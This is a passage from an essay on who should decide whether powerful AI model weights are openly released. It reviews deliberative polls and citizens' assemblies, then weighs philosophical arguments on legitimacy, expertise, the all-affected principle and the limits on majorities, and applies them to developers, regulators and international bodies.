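Two deliberative polls in late 2025 came closer to the question of control. In October, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed that state's law on AI that makes decisions about consumers, including the legal duties of those who develop and use it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law deals with predictive algorithms rather than generative AI, so participants were discussing a different kind of system from the models in the open-weights dispute.

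In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but open to it with safeguards, such as user approval before an agent completes an action. This suggests that people who look closely at a risky use of AI often want conditions on it instead of a plain yes or no. The same people might want conditions on open release, though a developer couldn't enforce a condition like user approval once the weights were public.

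### Citizens' juries and assemblies

A citizens' jury or assembly is usually smaller than a deliberative poll and lasts longer. Juries tend to have a dozen or two members, and assemblies have more. The members hear from experts and write recommendations together, so the result is a text that most of them can accept.

Of these exercises, the Swiss assembly seems to have come closest to addressing open models. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it in November 2025. Its AI centre wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and politics. On the first day, members heard an expert talk that covered open models, among other subjects, and questioned two members of parliament about regulation and digital sovereignty.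 They then chose five issues, set objectives for each, and voted on the wording of 20 proposals.

The 20 proposals included a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit whether AI followed ethical rules. Members also wanted lasting public money for AI research and named Apertus, a Swiss model with public weights, as an example, so they evidently didn't object to all open models. But people who want the state to fund an open model built by universities could also want approval to be required before anyone publishes a much more dangerous one, and none of the proposals dealt with that.

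In Britain, the People's Panel on AI spent a week in 2023 questioning experts and following events around the government's AI Safety Summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments.

Another exercise that year produced a different result. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) ran an online consultation, with a grant from OpenAI, in which people submitted short statements about AI and voted on one another's. Participants reached a consensus against a global AI agency but in favour of a permanent global forum on regulation. The difference from the People's Panel may be mostly one of wording, but the wording matters because a governing body might be able to forbid a release and a forum can't.

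In the same consultation, participants agreed by 83 votes to 4 that work on global regulation should involve the open-source community along with industry, academia and civil society. That would give the community a voice in making the rules, but it does not settle how the rules should treat release.

Agreement was much rarer on narrower questions. Of 389 statements about general priorities, 307 had at least 70% agreement. When a group of young people discussed whether AI should adapt its answers on human rights to local culture, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. Devine and colleagues conclude that broad consensus on governing AI may break down over specific decisions. But they chose the second topic because it was difficult, and different people took part, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The participants were also volunteers, and about half of those in the main international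 group worked in or around AI.

### Objections to deliberation

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. Organisers usually reply that they ask outsiders with different views to check it, as they did for the Meta forum and the forum on agents. These checks help to balance the arguments about each proposal, but they don't determine which proposals people discuss. All 38 proposals in the Meta forum concerned how chatbots should behave, and a briefing can cover those fairly without addressing whether Meta should publish its models.

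Small groups also give poor estimates of public opinion. Even if the 40 Swiss members had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would have been about 15 points. For the 393 Americans in the Meta forum, it would have been about 5 points before weighting. Defenders of juries can fairly reply that juries are meant to show which reasons persuade people and what compromises they accept. Running several juries separately would show whether different groups reach the same conclusions.

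Those who take part aren't typical either. In Switzerland, 11% of survey respondents placed themselves well to the right politically, compared with 7% of those willing to attend. The lottery raised that share only to 8%, and it couldn't correct for any interest in AI that led people to volunteer.

Organisers may also have a stake in the outcome. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company that pays for a forum can choose the topic and ignore the answer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised the OpenAI programme that funded Devine and colleagues. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that the programme never came close to the scale the company could have supported. She still wants AI companies to run a worldwide consultation, because no government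 can reach so many people so quickly. She wants publicly funded citizens' assemblies with official standing to revise the results later.

Universities have interests too. EPFL's AI centre organised the Swiss assembly, one of its professors gave the introductory talk, and the members then named EPFL among the institutions that should receive lasting research funding. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests they didn't feel pushed. But they might not have noticed if an important argument was missing.

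### Open weights remain untested

The closest thing to a public discussion of open weights was a government consultation that President Biden ordered in 2023. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public about models whose weights are widely available. *Talking to a Brick Wall* describes the exchange as dysfunctional. The agency asked some 52 questions, and most commenters concentrated on one or two. Anyone could write in, so the comments came from people who already cared about the subject, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds.

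It's hard to predict how a deliberative poll on open weights would turn out. Learning that release is permanent would probably make some participants more cautious. Some would doubt that a veto could achieve much, as the young voters doubted parental consent could, after learning how quickly open models catch up with closed ones and how many come from China. Others might decide that an international body should hold the veto.

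## How much weight should public preferences carry?

Suppose a company has trained one of the most capable models so far and could publish its weights tomorrow. In a new poll, as in the AI Policy Institute's poll from May 2024, 56% of respondents oppose the open release of powerful models, 15% favour it and 29% don't know. In a second poll, no proposed decision-maker has the trust of a majority. Assume that both polls are well worded and that people would give the same answers next month, though there are good reasons to doubt this about the real polls. How far these results should bind the company, a national regulator or an international body depends mostly on what gives anyone the right to decide.

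### Believing in an authority, and its having the right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive and normative meanings of "legitimate". In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if people believe it has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber thought this belief could come from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules, and that it makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit would. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if it actually has the right to decide, whatever anyone believes.

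An authority can be legitimate in one sense and not the other. An impostor in a police uniform has no right to direct traffic, but every driver may believe he does. Conversely, a parliament can lawfully create an agency that most citizens have never heard of.

A poll measures beliefs, so it can only establish sociological legitimacy, meaning that people believe a body has the right to decide. Concluding that the body actually has that right requires the further premise that public support confers it. More polling can't establish that premise, because even if 90% of respondents agreed with it, the poll would only show that they believe it.

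The polls in the imagined case don't even establish sociological legitimacy, because neither covered who people think has the right to decide. One covered whether developers should release powerful models, and the other covered whom people trust. A defendant can distrust a judge but accept that the judge may pass sentence, and a patient can trust her sister completely without thinking her sister may sign the prescription. So people might accept the authority of a body that few of them trust, or reject the authority of one that most of them trust.

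Philosophers disagree about what the missing premise should be. John Locke held that a government has authority only over people who consent to it, but answering "no" to a survey question about AI doesn't withdraw that consent. David Hume also objected in the eighteenth century that almost all states began in violence rather than consent.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a body normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. A developer has a strong reason not to help terrorists build a weapon, but it also wants to beat its rivals to market and may judge its own model too leniently. If a regulator would judge the model more accurately, it has authority over the developer on Raz's view, whether 56% of the public oppose or favour open release.

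Public opinion matters more under the political theorist David Beetham's view that power is legitimate if people's own beliefs can justify it. To apply this test, a pollster would ask what qualities people think a decider needs, such as expertise or independence from AI companies. Somebody could then check whether a proposed body has them.

### Will people cooperate with a body they distrust?

One argument for heeding the public doesn't depend on whether support confers a right. Sargent and colleagues, who ran the RAND survey on whom Americans trust to operate advanced AI, argue roughly as follows:

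1. An oversight body needs other people's cooperation to do its job.
2. People tend to resist a body they distrust.
3. So a body that people distrust may fail even if its methods are technically sound.
4. So whoever designs such a body has a reason to choose a form that people trust.

They support the second step with earlier research in which trust in institutions affected whether people accepted new technologies and followed the rules on them. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, similarly warn that policymakers who ignore public views may make rules that lack legitimacy and don't work well.

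One objection is that a regulator needs cooperation from developers, not the public, because a rule on releasing powerful models would mainly bind a small number of companies. If a company such as Amazon obeys the regulator, public distrust of the regulator hardly matters. Survey answers are also poor evidence that people would resist a rule. In its survey, RAND didn't ask people what they would do, and voters in one 2026 poll ranked AI last of 13 issues.

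But the teacher still has some influence, because legislators, who need her vote, control the regulator's budget and powers. Controls on open weights also need more people to cooperate than controls on most dangerous technologies do. Nobody can run a nuclear power station at home, but an engineer who thinks a ban is illegitimate can leak a model's weights, and thousands of strangers can then keep copies online. If leaks are the main worry, a designer should care most about what engineers and hobbyists think, and a national poll includes few of them.

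The practical argument also doesn't require majority trust. Polls usually ask whom people trust most, but people may cooperate with a body that wasn't their first choice. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 would most like the companies to decide, 35 the government, and 25 a panel of independent experts. If the panel is everyone else's second choice, it would beat the companies by 60 to 40 and the government by 65 to 35 in a head-to-head vote, despite having the fewest first choices. A designer who wants to avoid resistance should probably choose the panel. To find out whether there is a body most people would accept, pollsters would have to ask people to rank the candidates, or to say which ones they would refuse to accept.

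### Do people who bear a risk have a right to a say?

The democratic argument makes a stronger claim, that the public has a right to influence the decision:

1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that put them at serious risk.
2. Publishing the weights of a very capable model may put the public at serious risk, and nobody can undo it.
3. So the public is entitled to a say in who may publish such weights and when.

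Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, defends something close to the first premise. He argues that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. But the premise can't mean that each person may veto every risk. Drivers put pedestrians at slight risk without asking them, but pedestrians still have a say because they help elect the people who set speed limits. Similarly, the public could have a say in the rules for releasing models, and in who applies them, without voting on each model.

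Someone could accept all of this and still object that elections and legislation express the public's say better than polls do. Every adult citizen can normally vote, the candidates argue in public for months, and voters can remove the winners later. A poll of 1,053 people gives only those people a say, and they answer within seconds a question that somebody else chose, with no consequences if they are wrong. If citizens want to ban open release, they can elect legislators who promise to do it.

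An election reveals very little about what voters think on any one issue. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, while an American voter usually has two serious candidates to choose from. A legislator can win without learning what her voters think about open weights, and she may guess wrong. Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) cites a study by Broockman and Skovron that found a wide gap between what voters want on salient issues and what officials think they want.

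Wealth is another source of distortion. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, cites research by Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens in which politicians responded much more to the preferences of affluent people than to everyone else's. A well-run poll gives rich and poor the same weight, so it can help a legislator who wants to correct for this.

These replies show that representatives should take polls into account, not that polls can overrule them. If Congress debated open weights and voted to permit them, the 56% would have a grievance, but the law would still be valid. Even GovAI, which values opinion research partly because it gives a voice to people whom AI will affect, notes that surveys are a limited way for them to take part.

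The poll matters more where no legislature has decided. Congress hasn't voted on open release, so there is no decision for the poll to contradict. Its inaction may not mean that it chose to leave the matter to companies, since legislators also fail to act because they are busy or can't agree. That interpretation would be more convincing if Congress had considered a rule and rejected it. The 56% is therefore a good reason for Congress to take up the question, but a much weaker reason for it to choose any particular answer.

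### Can the public judge a technical danger?

Some people would give the poll no weight at all, on the following grounds:

1. Nobody should have power over others in a matter they can't judge competently.
2. Most people can't judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, or how soon a rival will publish one as good.
3. So most people's views on releasing models should carry no weight.

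The first premise resembles the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that political ignorance or incompetence can justify denying a citizen political authority over others. The second premise is hard to dispute, but it may also be true of many officials. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2023, 63% of the public in the United States and 66% in Britain thought government regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

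Defenders of democracy sometimes argue that a crowd can judge well even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem makes this precise. If 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 people, it is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than an individual when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,001 people is right only about 2% of the time. People who have all read about the same frightening incident, or the same impressive product, may well be more likely to be wrong than right, and their answers won't be independent. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for relying on a poll about a technical danger.

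The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a better reply in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). He accepts that citizens can't choose the best means of achieving their aims, and proposes that officials and experts work out the means after citizens have chosen society's aims, the limits on how it may pursue them, and what to give up when two aims conflict. He argues that experts shouldn't choose the aims, because people disagree deeply about values and there is no publicly accepted standard for identifying a moral expert. In his 2019 article, he adds that everyone already depends on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they couldn't explain, and usually gets what they want from them.

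On this view, the public would decide how much risk it will tolerate from open models, and for what benefits. Experts would estimate the risk of a given release. The May 2024 question combined these two judgments. Suppose one respondent would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for the benefits of an open model, but believes the chance is 1 in 100. Another would accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance and believes it is 1 in 10,000. Both say no. If experts then show that the chance is 1 in 5,000, the first respondent should change her answer and the second shouldn't. Christiano's proposal gives weight to respondents' tolerance for risk, which the 56% doesn't measure.

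Brennan criticises this division of labour in *Values-Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017). He compares it to a yacht whose owner picks the destination and whose captain does the sailing. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, but citizens often can't tell whether officials have achieved their aims. If unemployment doubles under a party that promised to reduce it, voters would need a lot of social science to know whether another party would have done better. Brennan also doubts that people reason better about values than about facts, or that they can choose sensible aims without knowing what they would have to give up for each.

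The public would have difficulty judging a regulator of open-weight models by its record, because disasters should be rare even if the regulator is bad. Suppose a careful board approves only models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a careless board approves models that each have a 5% chance. After 20 approvals, the careful board has an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99²⁰), and the careless board has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). A clean record is only 2.3 times as likely under the careful board. The public could trust the careless board for years, and nobody could withdraw the models it had approved once they were released.

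Christiano now concedes part of the point. He used to think it was enough for officials to pursue citizens' aims, but a critic, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are doing so. He thinks they can have it without becoming experts, as long as rival experts have incentives to expose one another's mistakes. Outsiders can then notice that something is wrong even if they can't follow the details. A release board could make this possible by publishing its reasons and letting rival laboratories and open-source developers examine its tests. But it would have to keep some evidence about weapons secret, so outside scrutiny would be weakest for the most dangerous models.

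The tradeoffs of each aim are an easier problem, since a deliberative poll can tell participants, before they choose, what they would probably give up at different levels of caution. Doubts about how well people reason about values are harder to answer, but they apply to experts too, and someone has to set the level of acceptable risk.

A more radical response is to let experts decide alone in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat. Even if they can be, open weights probably don't yet meet these conditions, because experts disagree about whether banning dangerous open models would be wise.

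### Does the rest of the world get a say?

A maxim of Roman law held that what touches everyone in the same way needs everyone's approval. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, put the modern version simply: people should be able to influence a collective decision that affects them. The argument for applying it to open weights is short:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect them.
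2. Publishing a model's weights can affect people anywhere, because anyone with an internet connection can download the weights and use them for or against others.
3. So people everywhere should be able to influence the decision.

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If 56% of them oppose open release, those opponents make up a little over 2% of the world's population. Nobody appears to have asked most people in other countries for their views.

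The political theorist Robert Goodin has defended giving foreigners a vote on such grounds. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he thinks the best reason for electorates to follow national borders is that people who live near one another used to have more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another than with strangers. But distance was only a rough guide to how much people affected one another, and it has become a worse one. If neighbours should vote together because they affect one another, so should distant people who affect one another as much. Open weights are a clear example, since distance hardly affects who can download and use them.

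Critics reply that a principle this broad would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. American interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should help set them. Goodin suggests that foreigners could vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federations let different levels of government decide different matters. He also points out that his principle determines only who should vote, and that other principles have to determine what should go to a vote. The argument therefore doesn't by itself justify an international board with power over releases.

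A narrower principle gives a say only to the people a law binds. An American rule against publishing weights would bind developers in the United States. A company in Nairobi might lose its supplier, but the rule wouldn't bind it, so the company would have no claim to a vote. Goodin notes that even this principle often extends beyond borders, because states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for crimes such as terrorism or counterfeiting their currency. If the United States made it a crime for anyone anywhere to pass on a banned model, foreigners would have a claim to a vote on that law under either principle.

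It is also unclear whether everyone's say should count equally. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses one rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects them, and another that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide between decisions as they like. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose 60 people with one unit at stake each oppose a release, and 40 people with three units each favour it. The opponents win 60 to 40 if everyone counts equally, but lose 120 to 60 if votes are weighted by stakes.

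A poll counts everyone equally, so it can't show whether the 15% who favour open release would lose more from a ban than the 56% who oppose it would gain. Opponents could have more at stake if open release exposes them to even a small chance of being killed. These stakes would be very hard to measure, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

The all-affected principle limits majorities that favour release as well as those that oppose it. If 56% of Americans supported publishing a dangerous model, they would be accepting a risk for Kenyans as well as for themselves.

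### What may a majority not decide?

Some decisions may be outside a majority's authority however many people take part. The argument goes:

1. A majority may not override certain basic rights, even by a fair vote.
2. Those rights may protect some people who publish or use open models.
3. So majority opposition to open release may not be enough to justify a ban.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy could have no limit on who votes but would still need limits on what they vote on, and that these limits follow from the logic of democracy itself. Christiano offers one explanation. He argues that democracy has authority because it treats citizens as equals in a way they can all see. A law that takes away one group's freedom of expression doesn't treat that group as equals, so the law loses some of its democratic authority. He thinks a basic economic minimum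 limits majorities for the same reason.

A researcher who publishes a model's weights could appeal to freedom of expression, although legal scholars are unsure whether weights count as speech. Someone who only uses an open model has a weaker claim. A hospital or start-up that relies on one would lose something important under a ban, but neither has a basic right to a particular piece of software. Christiano also thinks that a democracy should sometimes change its procedures so that the same minority doesn't lose every time. This principle could entitle people who depend on open models to a hearing, and perhaps to a place on the board that decides, but not to a veto.

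Supporters of a ban can cite in reply John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others. If a model would help strangers kill people, the freedom to publish it matters little in comparison.

This is a good reply for a model that would do such harm. But it justifies a rule about dangerous models, and the poll question was about "powerful" ones. Some powerful models may be safe enough to publish. Open release also isn't harmful just because most people dislike it. So if publishing weights is protected expression, a ban has to rest on evidence of what a model could do, and the size of the majority matters much less.

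The same limits would protect people who fear open release. If 90% of a country favoured publishing a model, that wouldn't entitle them to expose the other 10% to a serious risk of death.

### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists who study the European Union have faced a similar problem, because the EU makes binding decisions for people who feel little connection to it. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes three sources of legitimacy:

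- **Input:** citizens take part, and the people who govern respond to what they want.
- **Output:** policies work, and fit the public's values.
- **Throughput:** between the two, officials make decisions efficiently and openly, answer for them, and consult the groups concerned.

The distinction between input and output comes from Fritz Scharpf, who thought democracies need both. He concluded that the EU has to rely mainly on results, because Europeans lack the shared identity that would make a majority vote acceptable to the losers. Schmidt added throughput, which other scholars had largely neglected.

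Polls are a weak form of public input because officials don't have to respond to them. Some decisions need little direct input, though. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni cite Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies give important powers to bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts. A board that decides whether AI models are openly released could therefore be legitimate even if most people don't trust it.

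But people can judge a central bank by what happens to prices, whereas they could learn little about a release board from a clean safety record. At first, the board would have to rely mostly on a fair and open procedure and a mandate from elected legislators. The American government didn't publish its 2026 testing framework, so the framework does badly by that standard.

Some philosophers think a suitable democratic procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate, whatever the result. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. If a company tossed a coin to decide whether to publish its model's weights, the toss would favour nobody, but few people would accept the result. Defenders of democratic procedures answer that voting treats people as equals in a special way. That seems right, since a vote depends on people's judgments and a coin toss doesn't. But then a procedure has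 to do more than avoid favouritism, and an expert board that ignored every objection would have much the same fault as a coin toss.

Schmidt argues that a gain in one kind of legitimacy can help or hurt the others. A board that let outside researchers challenge its tests would improve its procedure and probably its decisions. Publishing every detail of how a model helped testers design a weapon would make the board more transparent, but could cause the harm it was set up to prevent.

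### What the developer, regulator and international body should do

The table applies the five arguments to the imagined case.

| Argument | Developer | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| People resist a body they distrust | Risks a public backlash if it publishes | Can manage without majority trust if legislators and developers cooperate | Needs the American and Chinese governments above all |
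| People at risk deserve a say | Shouldn't impose a serious risk on its own authority | May decide if an elected legislature gives it the power | Depends on governments, some of which their citizens can't vote out |
| The public sets aims and experts judge means | Can estimate risks but shouldn't set the acceptable level | Applies a level that the legislature has set | Needs a level that many countries accept |
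| Everyone affected deserves a say | Should consider people abroad | Represents only a small share of them | Could represent most of them |
| Majorities have limits | May have a right to publish safe models | Needs evidence of danger to forbid publication | Needs the same evidence |

The developer has the weakest claim to decide in favour of publishing the weights. Voters haven't authorised it to put them at risk, and it profits from some releases. It also can't count the 29% who don't know as agreeing, and so claim that 44% of the public don't object. Withholding the weights requires much less authority, because nobody is normally obliged to publish what they have made, and the developer can still release the model later. If the risk may be serious, the developer should probably wait for somebody with a better claim to decide.

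The poll is only a small part of the case for waiting, which would be nearly as strong if 56% had favoured open release. But waiting keeps the model from people who would have used it, and it makes the public little safer if a rival soon publishes something as good. A developer with good evidence that its model adds almost no risk has no strong reason to hold it back just because most people dislike open release in general.

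A national regulator needs legal authority to forbid releases. If an elected legislature has given it that authority, it may forbid them even if only a third of the public trust it, just as a court keeps its jurisdiction when its popularity falls. Its decisions could still be wrong. John Rawls, among others, held that an institution can be legitimate without being just. But the regulator shouldn't block the release of a safe model because 56% oppose open release. The legislature should consider the poll when it sets the acceptable level of risk, and the regulator should then apply that level to each model. A poll can't replace a law, so a regulator without legal authority should ask the legislature for it.

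An international body could represent far more of the people a release affects, but it would be further from their control. A Kenyan voter might elect a government that appoints one delegate out of fifty, and a Chinese citizen couldn't vote the Chinese government out. The people it represented would have even less of a shared identity than EU citizens do, so its legitimacy would depend heavily on good procedures and results. It shouldn't treat an American majority against open release as decisive, but it couldn't ignore that majority, because Congress could refuse to let the United States join, and the body would then have no power over most of the leading closed models.

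Some of these conclusions depend on the exact percentages much more than others. Suppose American opposition rose from 56% to 90%. A developer that published a model would have more reason to fear a backlash, and Congress would have a stronger reason to act. But an expert testing a particular model would learn nothing from this about whether it was dangerous, and the opponents would still be less than 4% of humanity. Nor would a 90% majority have a better claim than a 56% majority to forbid the publication of a harmless model.
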